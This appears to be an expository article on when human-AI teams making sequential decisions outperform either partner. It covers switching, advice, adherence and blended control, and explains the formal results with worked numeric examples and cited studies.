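# Human-AI Teams in Sequential Decisions: When the Combination Outperforms Either Partner

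## What it means for a team to outperform both partners

A human-AI team in a sequential task is a person and an algorithm that share control of a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Examples include a doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment from day to day with software that recommends doses, and a driver with a lane-keeping system. Researchers in robotics, operations management, machine learning and psychology all study these pairs, and much of their research is about whether the pair can do better than either the person or the algorithm alone.

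The popular name for a human-AI team, "centaur", comes from chess. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) describes the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, which people could enter together with a chess program. These mixed teams were called centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. In the wider sense, a centaur is any human and AI that act as one decision-maker.

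### A drive home, in words and symbols

A driver going home across a city with a navigation app has to pick a road at every junction, and each choice determines which junction comes next.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's location, the traffic and the remaining fuel. The actions are the roads the driver can take. Each action brings a reward, a number that scores its immediate result, such as minus one for every minute on that stretch. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness ("at the bridge, turn left three times out of four"). The value of a state is the total reward the driver can expect from there onward by following a given policy. The road with the highest immediate reward often does not lead to the highest value, as when a detour adds two minutes now but saves ten at the bridge.

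Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. In state s, a policy π picks action a with probability π(a | s). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and pays out a reward r. The value of starting in s and following π is

V(s, π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything chance might do, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. For a task that is sure to end, such as a game of chess, γ can simply be 1. The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to carry any piece of history that still matters.

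The driver and the app may not see the same state. The driver may have heard about a burst water main on the radio, while the app has live speeds from streets the driver cannot see. A hidden state is a part of the state that a decision-maker cannot see and has to infer, and a belief is the set of probabilities the decision-maker assigns to what it could be. In the model that Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) use in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, the person observes the full state, while the software gets a version that may be missing something, such as what a patient said in conversation.

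### Complementarity and augmentation

Write V(human) for the value when the person's policy runs the whole task, V(AI) for the value when the algorithm's policy does, and V(team) for what the two achieve together, each averaged over the situations in which the task can start. The team shows complementarity if

V(team) > max{V(human), V(AI)}

A team shows augmentation if V(team) > V(human), whether or not it beats the AI. Terms for outperforming both partners vary. Shoresh and Loewenstein call it synergy, as do Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of experiments. Gonzalez and colleagues call it complementarity in their 2026 framework for decision-making teams, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*.

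Augmentation can be easy to achieve. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve by following every recommendation without thinking, as Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They ask why, ethics and law aside, anyone would then keep the person in the process. Comparing the team only with the unaided human does not distinguish this obedience from collaboration, because it leaves V(AI) unmeasured. The problem also appears in earlier work on AI systems that explain their recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed that work in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that explanations had helped teams only where the AI alone would have beaten both the human and the best team.

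Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows how misleading it can be to omit the AI's solo score. When judging whether hotel reviews were real or fake, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%. Only the bird team outperformed both partners, while the hotel-review team was four points less accurate than the AI alone. Without the AI's solo scores, the hotel-review team would look like the greater success, because it improved on people alone by 14 points, compared with 9 for the bird team.

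Augmentation is still the right test where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every prescription wants to know whether the software helps the doctor. It cannot let the software prescribe alone, which is the option V(AI) measures.

Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, but *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure of how much a team could have improved on its better partner. In the paper's illustration, a human and an AI each face the same 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5 cases. A team that always picked the right partner would make only those 5 errors, 8 fewer than the AI. If the actual team makes 9 errors, it has complementarity, with 4 errors fewer than the AI. That is 31% of the possible improvement, since a perfect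 team would make no errors and so remove all 13 of the AI's.

Distinguishing a team's potential from its result helps diagnose why it failed to outperform both partners. Steyvers and Kumar note that a team may have had nothing to gain, for instance when one partner is much weaker and errs on the same cases as the other. Or the team may have had potential, but the person trusted the AI in the wrong places. Better training might fix the second problem but not the first.

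### A task in two steps

Suppose that rescuing a lost hiker requires choosing the right valley and then spotting the hiker in drone footage of it. The human, who knows the area, chooses the right valley with probability 0.9 but spots the hiker with probability 0.5. The AI's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, respectively. For now, we assume that the chance of success at the second step depends only on who takes it. If the reward is 1 for a rescue and 0 otherwise, the value equals the probability of a rescue.

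| Chooses the valley | Scans the footage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| AI | AI | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% |
| Human | AI | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| AI | Human | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| Coin flip | Coin flip | 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5% |

The same two partners, with the same skills, can score anywhere from 30% to 81% as a team, depending on the selector, which is the person, program or rule that decides at each step whose choice the team carries out. With a good selector, the team beats its better member by 27 points. When a coin flip decides, the team scores 52.5%, which is augmentation because the human alone scored 45%, but falls short of complementarity.

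If a weighted coin toss at each step gives that step to the AI seven times in eight and to the human otherwise, the team succeeds 0.6375 × 0.85 = 54.2% of the time, slightly more than the AI's 54%. Random assignment can't beat the better partner in a single decision, because a weighted average of two success rates always lies between them. Over two steps the success rates multiply, and the coin sometimes happens to give the first step to the human and the second to the AI.

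The example also shows that a team can stop outperforming both partners when the AI improves. If a newer AI chooses the right valley with probability 0.95 and scans as well as before, it succeeds 85.5% of the time alone, and handing any step to the human lowers that rate. A study that compared the team only with the unaided human would still report a large benefit.

### What a series adds to a single decision

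Hemmer and colleagues' 25 cases are independent of each other, and Steyvers and Kumar likewise confine their review to independent tasks. An error on one case therefore doesn't affect the next, whereas an error in a sequence can affect later steps. If a twenty-step task leaves no room for error, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Many real tasks let people recover from a slip, but the arithmetic also explains why one well-placed intervention can help so much. If the person succeeds only half the time on one step and 95% of the time on the rest, overall success drops to 19%. A partner who raises that one step to 95% brings overall success back to 36%.

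When partners make decisions in sequence, each must also act from the situation the other leaves, which the hiker example was too simple to show. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, observe that chess players often take a move from a strong engine and then cannot follow it up. A brilliant move can leave a weaker partner in a position where they cannot find the good continuation.

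The best first move can depend on who makes the second. In an invented example, an AI makes the first of two moves and can choose a sharp move, which works 90% of the time, or a plain one, which works 80% of the time. If the AI also makes the second move, it finishes the task 95% of the time after either move works, so the sharp move is better, with an overall success rate of 85.5% against 76%. But suppose a human makes the second move, and finishes 40% of the time after the sharp move works and 70% after the plain one does. Then the plain move is better, at 56% against 36%.

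In a single decision, the strongest expert available is the best judge of the partners' proposals. Shoresh and Loewenstein argue that this is much less clear in a series of decisions, because the expert scores each move as if the expert would make all the later moves alone, when in fact the team's members will make them.

Mixing two sound plans can work worse than following either one. Suppose a driver knows a route home that goes north at two successive junctions, and an app recommends one that goes south at both. Either route always gets the driver home, but any combination of the two ends at a closed road. A driver who chooses between them at random at each junction, with equal probability, gets home only half the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) prove in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that even rare departures from an algorithm's recommendations can make the result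 arbitrarily worse than what either the algorithm or the person's old routine would have achieved. They also construct cases where the mixture is strictly better than both.

### Ways to share control

How the partners divide the work decides which of these effects a team is exposed to.

Under switching, a selector assigns each step to one partner. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) treats the selector as a separate policy that chooses who acts based on the current state and who acted last. The policy aims to minimize a total cost with three parts: the cost of the action in the environment, the cost of having that partner in control, and a cost for each switch, since a handover adds to the person's mental load. A team that narrowly outperforms both partners on the task alone may no longer do so when the demands on the human's attention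 are included.

With an override, the AI's proposed action goes ahead unless the human replaces it. The human has to notice a bad proposal in time, which is a different skill from choosing well. In their review of assistive and rehabilitation robotics, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) favour keeping the human as team leader with the power to override the AI, partly because this preserves accountability.

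Advice reverses the default: the AI recommends and the human acts. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet capture this with one number, the adherence θ, or how often the human follows the recommendation. The policy the team really carries out is then

π(team) = θ π(AI) + (1 − θ) π(human)

The loaded coin in the hiker example is this formula with θ = 7/8. The formula also explains the paper's title, since recommendations that would be best for someone who always follows them may be poor for someone who follows them only some of the time.

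An action set prevents the human from ignoring the AI. In the system of Straitouri and colleagues, an AI scores every possible action from 0 to 1, adds a small random boost to every score except the highest, and keeps the actions that score within a margin ε of the top. The human must choose from that list. It contains every action when ε = 1 and shrinks as ε approaches 0, until only the AI's top-scoring action is left and the human has no choice. The designers tune ε by trying different values and comparing the total reward, so nobody has to teach the human when to trust the AI.

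Partners can also share control of the moves, as in two chess formats that Hamade and colleagues use. In one, a fair coin decides before each move whether the stronger or the weaker teammate plays it, without consulting the other. In the other, "hand and brain" chess, one partner names the type of piece to move, and the other chooses which piece of that type to move and where.

Blended controls suit tasks where actions are quantities, such as steering angles or the speed of a robot arm. *SAPS*, a robotics paper, credits Dragan and Srinivasa with the formal treatment: *SAPS* (2026) describes a function that arbitrates between the human's command and the machine's. Farhadi and colleagues give the common version as a weighted sum,

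u = (1 − α) u(human) + α u(AI)

where u is the command sent to the device and α sets the AI's share, from none at 0 to all at 1. Many systems raise α when the software is more confident about what the user is trying to do. Blending has a hazard of its own. If the human steers left around a tree and the AI steers right around it, the average goes straight into the trunk.

The tree is an action that neither partner proposed. Such actions can be good as well as bad, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts the possibility of a new answer as part of what separates collaboration from mere reliance on an AI. A pure selector cannot produce a new answer. In Hemmer and colleagues' 25 cases, switching could correct at most 8 of the AI's errors, and the 5 cases that both partners got wrong would need an exchange that produced a new answer.

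### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can show that a certain kind of team will always, or never, outperform both partners on tasks that meet the proof's assumptions. Whether a particular doctor and program meet those assumptions has to be checked separately.

Simulations replace the person with a behavioural clone, a model trained on records of human decisions to choose as people do. Researchers can then run a thousand games from the same openings with each partner alone and with both together, so all three values come from identical conditions. Shoresh and Loewenstein use this method and acknowledge that they did not test teams with real humans. Their clone is also a fixed network, so it cannot learn a partner's habits during a match.

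Competition records, such as those from freestyle chess, involve real people with strong reasons to try hard. But the entrants chose how to play and what software to bring, and nobody randomly assigned the same players to compete with and without a machine. A winning team may have won because of the combination, or because it had an unusually able operator with better equipment.

Laboratory experiments can make that random assignment and run the AI alone on the same tasks, so they are the cleanest test of complementarity in real people. Their weakness is that participants get little time with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review and reports that most of the research left out features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Vaccaro and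 colleagues also warn that the set-ups researchers tend to study may not resemble how people use AI outside the laboratory.

Field data come from experienced people doing their actual jobs, with something at stake. But they tend to lack V(AI), because a hospital or a retailer has little reason to let an algorithm run unattended just to supply a baseline. Field studies can therefore test for augmentation more easily than for complementarity.

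## Theory: when switching between two policies beats both

The easiest human-AI team to analyse mathematically has two fixed policies, the human's and the AI's, and a selector that switches between them. Suppose the selector has, for every state, each partner's expected reward for finishing the task alone from there. An obvious rule, called max-following, is to compare these expected rewards at every step and let the partner with the higher one act.

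In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020), Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal proved that max-following never does worse than the better partner. They wanted a program to learn from several imperfect teachers, which could be people or software. One of their examples is a self-driving car that learns from human drivers and automatic controllers. Roboticists had already used a similar rule, but without a proof that it worked.

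### Why following the leader is safe

Call the partner with the higher value in a state the leader there. The proof starts at the end of the task and works backwards. Once the task is over there is nothing left to earn, so the team and both partners all have a value of zero. Now take an earlier state s, and suppose we have already shown that the team does at least as well as the better partner from every later state. If the human leads in s, the human acts, collects a reward r and moves the task to a new state s′. Then

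V(team, s) = E[r + V(team, s′)]

≥ E[r + max{V(human, s′), V(AI, s′)}]

≥ E[r + V(human, s′)] = V(human, s)

The first inequality is our assumption about later states. The second holds because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as either one. Since the human leads in s, the team does at least as well from s onward as either partner alone. If the AI leads, the same argument works with the names swapped. Repeating the argument one step earlier each time extends the result back to the start of the task.

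The second inequality is strict if there is some chance that the lead changes hands, with the AI leading in s′. Each time the lead changes hands, the team gains the size of the new lead. For two partners, the team's value at the start equals the leader's value there plus the expected total of these gains. If the lead never changes hands, the team does exactly as well as whoever led at the start. It can still show complementarity if the human leads in some starting situations and the AI in others.

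Cheng and colleagues give a small example in which one policy always goes left and the other always goes right. Each earns 1/2 alone. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns 1, the maximum. The gain from switching can be arbitrarily large. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a "left" policy and a "right" policy each run out of rewards after collecting at most 2 points, however long the task lasts. Max-following moves back and forth between the rewards and collects a point at every step.

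In practice, nobody knows the values exactly. Hussing and colleagues show that if the chosen partner's value is always within β of the leader's, the team falls short of the better partner by at most about β per step. But even small errors can eliminate the gain from switching. In another of their examples, a tiny error at the first step sends the team the wrong way, and it earns nothing instead of the almost one point per step it would have earned with correct values. A selector with rough estimates is therefore fairly safe to use, but it may not improve much on the better partner.

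They also tested an algorithm that learns the values from experience, using a simulated robot arm. They took pairs of policies trained for other jobs, such as putting a box in a trash can and pushing a plate, and gave each pair a new job, such as pushing the box. The combination at least matched the better policy in every pairing, and in some it completed a job that neither policy could do alone. Both partners were programs, so the test provides little evidence about how well a selector could estimate the value of a person's policy.

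### What the rule misses

Max-following gains nothing in the hiker example, where the human is better at choosing the valley (0.9 against 0.6) and the AI is better at scanning the footage (0.9 against 0.5).

| State | Human finishes alone | AI finishes alone | Max-following picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 54% | AI |
| In the right valley | 50% | 90% | AI |

The AI takes both steps, and the team succeeds 54% of the time. A different selector could have reached 81% by giving the human the first step and the AI the second. Max-following misses this plan because it compares only what each partner would achieve by finishing alone. The human is much better at choosing valleys, but poor scanning lowers the human's value at the start.

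Suppose the human gets better at scanning and now succeeds 65% of the time. The human alone would then rescue the hiker 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5% of the time, more than the AI's 54%, so max-following gives the human the first step. In the right valley, the AI takes over because its success rate is 25 points higher, and the team succeeds 58.5% + 0.9 × 25% = 81% of the time. The human's improvement at scanning raises the team's success rate by 27 points, even though the human never scans in the team.

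The way to find the best plan is backward induction over who acts. Let W(s) be the most that any selector could achieve from state s with these two partners. Then

W(s) = max over partners k of E[r + W(s′), if k acts in s]

The calculation starts with the last step. In the right valley the AI is the better scanner, so W = 0.9 there. At the start, the human's choice is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the AI's is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, so the human should choose.

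The shortfall can be far larger than 27 points. Hussing and colleagues describe a task with three policies, which always go right, left and up. In one state, only the "right" policy would earn anything alone, and it would earn almost nothing, so max-following goes right. The best plan is to go left and then up, which earns a point at nearly every remaining step. In another state, all three policies are worth zero alone, and how the selector breaks the tie determines whether the team earns nothing or nearly a point per step.

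Cheng and colleagues propose a fix that takes less computation and looks only one step ahead. It scores each action by its immediate reward plus the value of whichever partner would do better alone from the next state. This is enough to find the 81% plan, because only one step remains after the first. It is also still guaranteed to do at least as well as the better partner. But in longer tasks, its scores are still based on a single partner finishing the job, and Cheng and colleagues construct one case where it does worse than max-following and another where it does better.

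Backward induction has no such weakness, but it requires knowing how each partner would act in every state and what would follow from each action. Someone who knew what would follow from each action could often compute the best possible policy and wouldn't need the partners. Backward induction is therefore most useful where the partners have to make the decisions anyway, for example because the law requires a person to make some of them.

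### The continuation error

A different mistake arises when a strong outside expert chooses between the partners' proposals. Suppose the partners propose these two moves:

| Proposal | Value if the expert plays on | Value if the team plays on |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Move B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The expert picks move A, and the team ends up with 0.30 when it could have had 0.60. The expert has judged the move by a continuation that the team will not play. We can call this the continuation error. Selectors in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess simulations have the same problem.

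Max-following also gets the continuation wrong, since it assumes that one partner will finish alone, but its estimate is never too high. The team can always let one partner finish, so it can achieve at least the value that the selector used, which is why the guarantee holds. An expert's estimate can exceed what the team can achieve. The team may be unable to reach 0.95 after move A, and it can end up doing worse than both partners. Using a stronger expert does not solve this, because it can widen the gap between what the expert could achieve from a position and what the team could.

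The remedy is to score each proposal by what the team itself would go on to achieve. This is somewhat circular, because the team's future results depend on the selector's later choices. Backward induction avoids the circularity by solving the last step first and working backward. When nobody knows the partners' policies in advance, the selector has to learn the team's value from experience.

### Learning who should act

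Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues start from two partners whose policies are fixed but unknown. Their method splits each step into two layers. The selector first chooses who acts, and that partner's policy produces an action. The action then produces the next state. If d is the partner who acted last, the lowest expected cost from state s onward is

v(s, d) = min over partners k of {control cost of k + cost of switching from d to k + E[c + v(s′, k)]}

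where c is the cost of the action in the environment. This is backward induction, and since v is the team's own future cost, it avoids the continuation error.

To learn the unknown parts, the algorithm counts how often each partner takes each action and where each action leads. Before each new run of the task, it finds the most favourable partner behaviour and environment that still fit the counts, then plans as if they were real. This optimism leads it to try partners it knows little about, and if they do worse than assumed, the new counts correct its estimates.

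The algorithm's regret is how much worse it does in total than the best possible selector. With high probability, regret is guaranteed to grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For a single team, the proven bound is slightly worse than that of a standard learning algorithm that ignores the two layers. Separating the layers helps when there are several teams, because what the algorithm learns about the road with one driver still applies to the next.

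The test was a simulated three-lane road, where the driver lost 2 points for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for running into a car. The machine had trained on empty roads and was nearly perfect there. The simulated human judged the next three cells with some random error, and was more reliable than the machine in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 ten-step drives, the algorithm learned to use the machine on quiet roads and the human in traffic. Its regret levelled off, while the regret of each partner alone kept rising at a steady rate, so the team eventually outperformed both. The standard algorithm did about as well with one team, but much worse with ten teams of different drivers.

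But a machine trained to drive alone may not be the best partner. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) train the machine's policy together with the selector. "Triage" means assigning each decision to the machine or the human. They look for the machine and selector that together give the lowest expected total cost with a given human, including any cost for letting either partner take control.

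Their algorithm learns to estimate the team's future cost while also learning a machine policy that lowers it. At each step the selector normally picks the partner with the lower estimated cost, but occasionally picks the other to keep learning. The first stage of training uses recordings of the human working alone, which is safe but can't show how the human behaves when a machine keeps taking over and handing back control. The second stage lets the two work together and adjusts for any change in the human's behavior. The proofs give the direction in which to adjust the machine's policy and show that the cost estimates converge if the selector's rule stays fixed. In the real algorithm that rule keeps changing, so there is no proof that the method finds the best pair.

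Straitouri and colleagues tested it on a similar simulated road with twenty-step drives. In one scenario, the human looked only one step ahead and did not notice cars, while the machine could not recognise grass. The team did better than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time. In another, the machine recognised everything, but each step of machine control added a one-point penalty, to represent a human who wanted to stay in charge. The team again had the lowest total penalty, with the machine driving about 25% of the time. The penalty for machine control probably explains much of that result, since it would add 20 points if the machine drove the whole way.

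In these two scenarios, a machine trained to drive alone did about as well with a learned selector as one trained together with the selector. Joint training helped in a third scenario, where the human briefly failed to notice cars after taking over. The machine trained alone handed over control just before a stone, which it couldn't recognise, and the distracted human drove into a car. The jointly trained machine had learned to keep control at that point.

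Both methods can try things out and see what happens. Many organisations have only records of past decisions, and a record shows the result of the chosen action but not of the alternatives. If a lender offered a customer a loan at 9%, nobody knows what profit a 7% offer would have brought. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, learn from such records both a policy for the AI and a rule for deferral, meaning which cases to leave to a human. They choose the two to maximize

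Σ { d(x)(r − C(x)) + (1 − d(x)) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × r }

The sum is over past cases. For each case, x is the recorded information, a is the action the human took and r is the resulting reward. The probability of deferring to the human is d(x), and the cost of the human's time is C(x). The fraction is the AI's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the human's. If humans offered 9% to such customers one time in five and the AI would do so three times in five, a case with that offer counts three times towards the AI's score.

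The algorithm can train the AI first and the deferral rule afterwards, or train both together. Gao and colleagues explain why this choice matters using the example of an AI too simple to handle all cases well. If the AI is trained first, it becomes mediocre on every case, and the deferral rule then sends them all to the expensive human. Joint training allows the AI to specialise in a group of cases that it handles well. In tests with real human responses and partly simulated data, the combination earned more than either the human or the AI alone.

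Their weighting gives a correct estimate on average only if the human had some chance of choosing every action and no unrecorded factor influenced both the human's choice and its result. The first condition fails if, say, an airline's staff never offer double the fare as compensation. The second is a problem for human-AI teams, because one of the best reasons to have a team is that the person knows something the software doesn't. Gao and colleagues also treat cases as independent. In a sequence, the weights for successive steps multiply, so twenty steps with a weight of 2 each would give one record a weight of about a million.

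### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues identify two sources of complementarity. The first is information asymmetry, where the partners know different things. A radiologist can talk to the patient, while an AI may have only the scan, and a car's laser sensors can measure things the driver cannot see. The second is capability asymmetry, where the partners process the same information differently. People can learn a task from a few examples and reason about causes, while AI models need a lot of data but can detect very small variations in it.

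Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in an experiment. In one, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and people who received its estimates could also see a photograph of the house. In the other, people classified images with help from one of two AI models. One model's abilities differed more from theirs than the other's did. Both kinds of asymmetry increased the teams' potential and actual gains, and the teams outperformed either partner alone.

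A selector can exploit differences in ability if it can identify which partner is better suited to each state. Differences in information are harder to exploit, because a selector without access to what the human has noticed may be unable to identify when the human should lead.

If the partners make the same mistakes, switching between them doesn't help. Suppose each partner chooses correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time, so a perfect selector would be right 96% of the time. If they always err together, it would be right only 80% of the time. On a ten-step task where any mistake means failure, the selector would succeed 66% of the time with independent errors and 11% with shared ones.

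*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) reports a related result by Donahue and colleagues about single decisions. If one partner is at least as good as the other on every type of case, and the team's error rate on each type is between theirs, the team cannot outperform both. In a sequence, this reasoning applies to skill at each step, not to value. In the hiker example, the AI's value was at least as high as the human's in every state, but the human could still add 27 points.

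Ferrario also proves that no selector can achieve complementarity under a stricter benchmark, which requires the team to beat a hypothetical judge who picks the better of the two predictions in every case. A selector can at best match this judge, but it can still outperform both partners, so the proof doesn't contradict the results above.

The stricter benchmark helps show when a team should blend its answers instead of choosing between them. If a house is worth $300,000 and the partners estimate $280,000 and $330,000, a selector will be wrong by at least $20,000. A blend with 60% weight on the lower estimate is exactly right. Ferrario shows that, over many cases, blending numbers can beat the judge if the human's estimate tends to differ from the AI's in the direction of the truth.

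Blending probabilities in this way does not work. If one partner puts the chance of a disease at 70% and the other at 90%, any figure in between is less accurate than 90% if the patient is ill and less accurate than 70% if the patient is healthy. To beat both, the team sometimes has to be more confident than either partner.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When partners have separate evidence, their agreement can justify greater confidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%, which could justify starting treatment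 even if a single flag would not.

Now suppose the AI's flag rests on exactly the same evidence as the doctor's. The second flag adds no information, and the true chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1%, and will treat about 14 healthy people for every sick one. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in people making other kinds of decisions.

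Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of an AI's advice equals the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for how badly the person uses it. If the penalty is larger, the person would do better without the AI. They work out the balance for someone who has to estimate a quantity, where the loss is the squared error. Let p be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, h the precision of the human's evidence and m that of the AI's, so that larger numbers mean better evidence. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. The expected losses are

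L(human) = 1 / (p + h)

L(AI) = 1 / (p + m)

L(team) = 1 / T + 2λm / T², where T = p + h + m

The last term of L(team) is the penalty for overlap, including the double counting. Even a weak AI helps the human when λ is below one half, but when λ is above one half, the AI does harm unless m exceeds (p + h)(2λ − 1). Once λ reaches 1/2 + h / (2(p + h)), the team cannot outperform both partners, however good or bad the AI is.

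If two thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with the human's, and p and h are both 1, an AI with a precision below 0.67 makes the human worse. Between 0.67 and about 1.11, the team outperforms both partners. Above about 1.11, the AI does better alone. If the overlap is three quarters, there is no range of AI precision in which the team outperforms both partners.

In this model, if a person keeps making the same mistake while the AI improves, the team will eventually do worse than the AI alone. This would never happen if the person combined the evidence perfectly, because their own evidence would always add something. The model covers a single decision. The problem could get worse in a sequence, since both partners watch the same events and their evidence may overlap more as the task goes on. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing displays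 that separate the AI's new information from what the person already knows.

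## Theory: the AI's best reply to a human whose policy is fixed

A selector can only choose between the two partners' existing policies, but designers can often change the AI's policy even when they can't change the human's. The AI's best reply is the policy that does best given how the human behaves. It usually differs from the policy that would be best if the AI acted alone.

### The human as part of the environment

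Suppose both partners see the full state and the human's policy never changes. The AI can then treat the human like traffic or weather, as something to predict and plan around. Let m be the AI's move, such as a recommendation, and let h(a | s, m) be the probability that the human responds to it in state s by carrying out action a. For the AI, the probability that its move leads to state s′ is

P(s′ | s, m) = Σ h(a | s, m) × P(s′ | s, a)

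where the sum is over all the actions the human might take. Rewards average out in the same way. The result is a new Markov decision process in which only the AI has choices to make, so standard planning methods can solve it. As Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, this works if the fixed policy depends only on the current state.

Whatever the AI recommends and however the human responds, the team's combined behavior is itself a policy, so the team can at most match an AI whose solo policy is optimal. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that complementarity is therefore impossible in their model if either partner's policy is optimal. When the human has the final say, the AI's best reply to a human who performs worse than it does is mostly a way to achieve augmentation.

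Complementarity remains possible if the AI lacks something, such as knowledge of what the person wants. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an AI that advised simulated people on planning day trips and managing inventory, without knowing their goals in advance. The AI did better than systems that first asked about the goals and then made all the decisions. It also did better when it inferred and allowed for the person's biases.

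### Advice that people follow only sometimes

Suppose a driver can take a safe route, which gives a reward of 6, or a risky one, which gives 10 if the driver makes the correct turn at the next junction and 0 otherwise. Without advice, the driver takes the safe route, and would make the wrong turn if they reached that junction. An app that could drive the car itself would take the risky route and get 10.

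Now suppose the app can only give advice, and the driver follows each recommendation with probability θ. If the app recommends the risky route and then the right turn, the driver takes the safe route with probability 1 − θ and completes the risky one with probability θ × θ. The expected reward is

6(1 − θ) + 10θ²

At 50% adherence this is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, which is worse than no advice. Recommending the risky route is worthwhile only if adherence is above 60%.

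| Adherence | Reward if the app recommends the risky route | Best first recommendation | Reward with the best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1 | Safe | 6 |
| 50% | 5.5 | Safe | 6 |
| 60% | 6 | Either | 6 |
| 80% | 7.6 | Risky | 7.6 |
| 100% | 10 | Risky | 10 |

Low adherence is common. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%.

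The app can find the best advice by working backward. At the junction, it should recommend the right turn, which makes the junction worth 10θ. At the start, the risky route is then worth 10θ and the safe one 6, so the risky route is better only if θ is above 0.6. The app avoids the continuation error this way because it values the junction by what this driver would achieve there with this app.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the same approach works in general. The highest value the team can reach from state s satisfies

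W(s) = max over actions a of {θ E[r + γW(s′), if a] + (1 − θ) E[r + γW(s′), if the human's usual choice]}

To solve this equation, a computer can start with a guess of zero for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeat until they stop changing. The best advice in each state is the action that gives the maximum. This advice never needs to be random or depend on earlier events.

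Advice computed this way can't make the human worse off on average, because the AI can always recommend what the human would have done anyway. Higher adherence also never lowers the value, because the AI can reproduce the results of lower adherence by sometimes recommending the human's usual choice.

The best advice stays the same over a range of adherence levels and then switches, as it does at 60% in the example. If adherence is close enough to 100%, the best advice is the same as for someone who always obeys. Adherence makes no difference to the best advice when today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients. Ignoring advice then wastes an opportunity, but it can't leave the person in a situation they handle badly.

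The loss from ignoring adherence can be arbitrarily large in theory, but it was modest in the two problems that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. If the operator's habit was never to repair it, they earned up to 13% less with standard advice than with advice that accounted for adherence. If the operator's habit was to repair the machine once it had broken, the largest loss was 4%.

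The second problem was choosing a low, medium or high drug dose as a patient's health changed. Standard advice lost up to 6.5% when the person habitually chose the low dose, about 1% when they habitually chose the medium dose, and almost nothing when they habitually chose the high dose. The loss therefore depends on how much damage the person's habits do in the situations the advice leads to, as well as on how often the person ignores the advice.

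The value of a recommendation also depends on how adherence varies between people, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose half of all drivers follow every recommendation and the other half follow none. Average adherence is still 50%, but recommending the risky route now earns 10 from the first group and 6 from the second, for an average of 8. It earned 5.5 when each driver followed half the advice, because some drivers followed the first recommendation and ignored the second. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's result for random adherence assumes that decisions to follow advice are independent from one step to the next, so designers need to check whether this is true.

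### When to give advice

People may be more likely to follow some recommendations than others. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let adherence depend on both the state and the recommended action. They also allow the AI to say nothing, in which case the human follows their usual policy.

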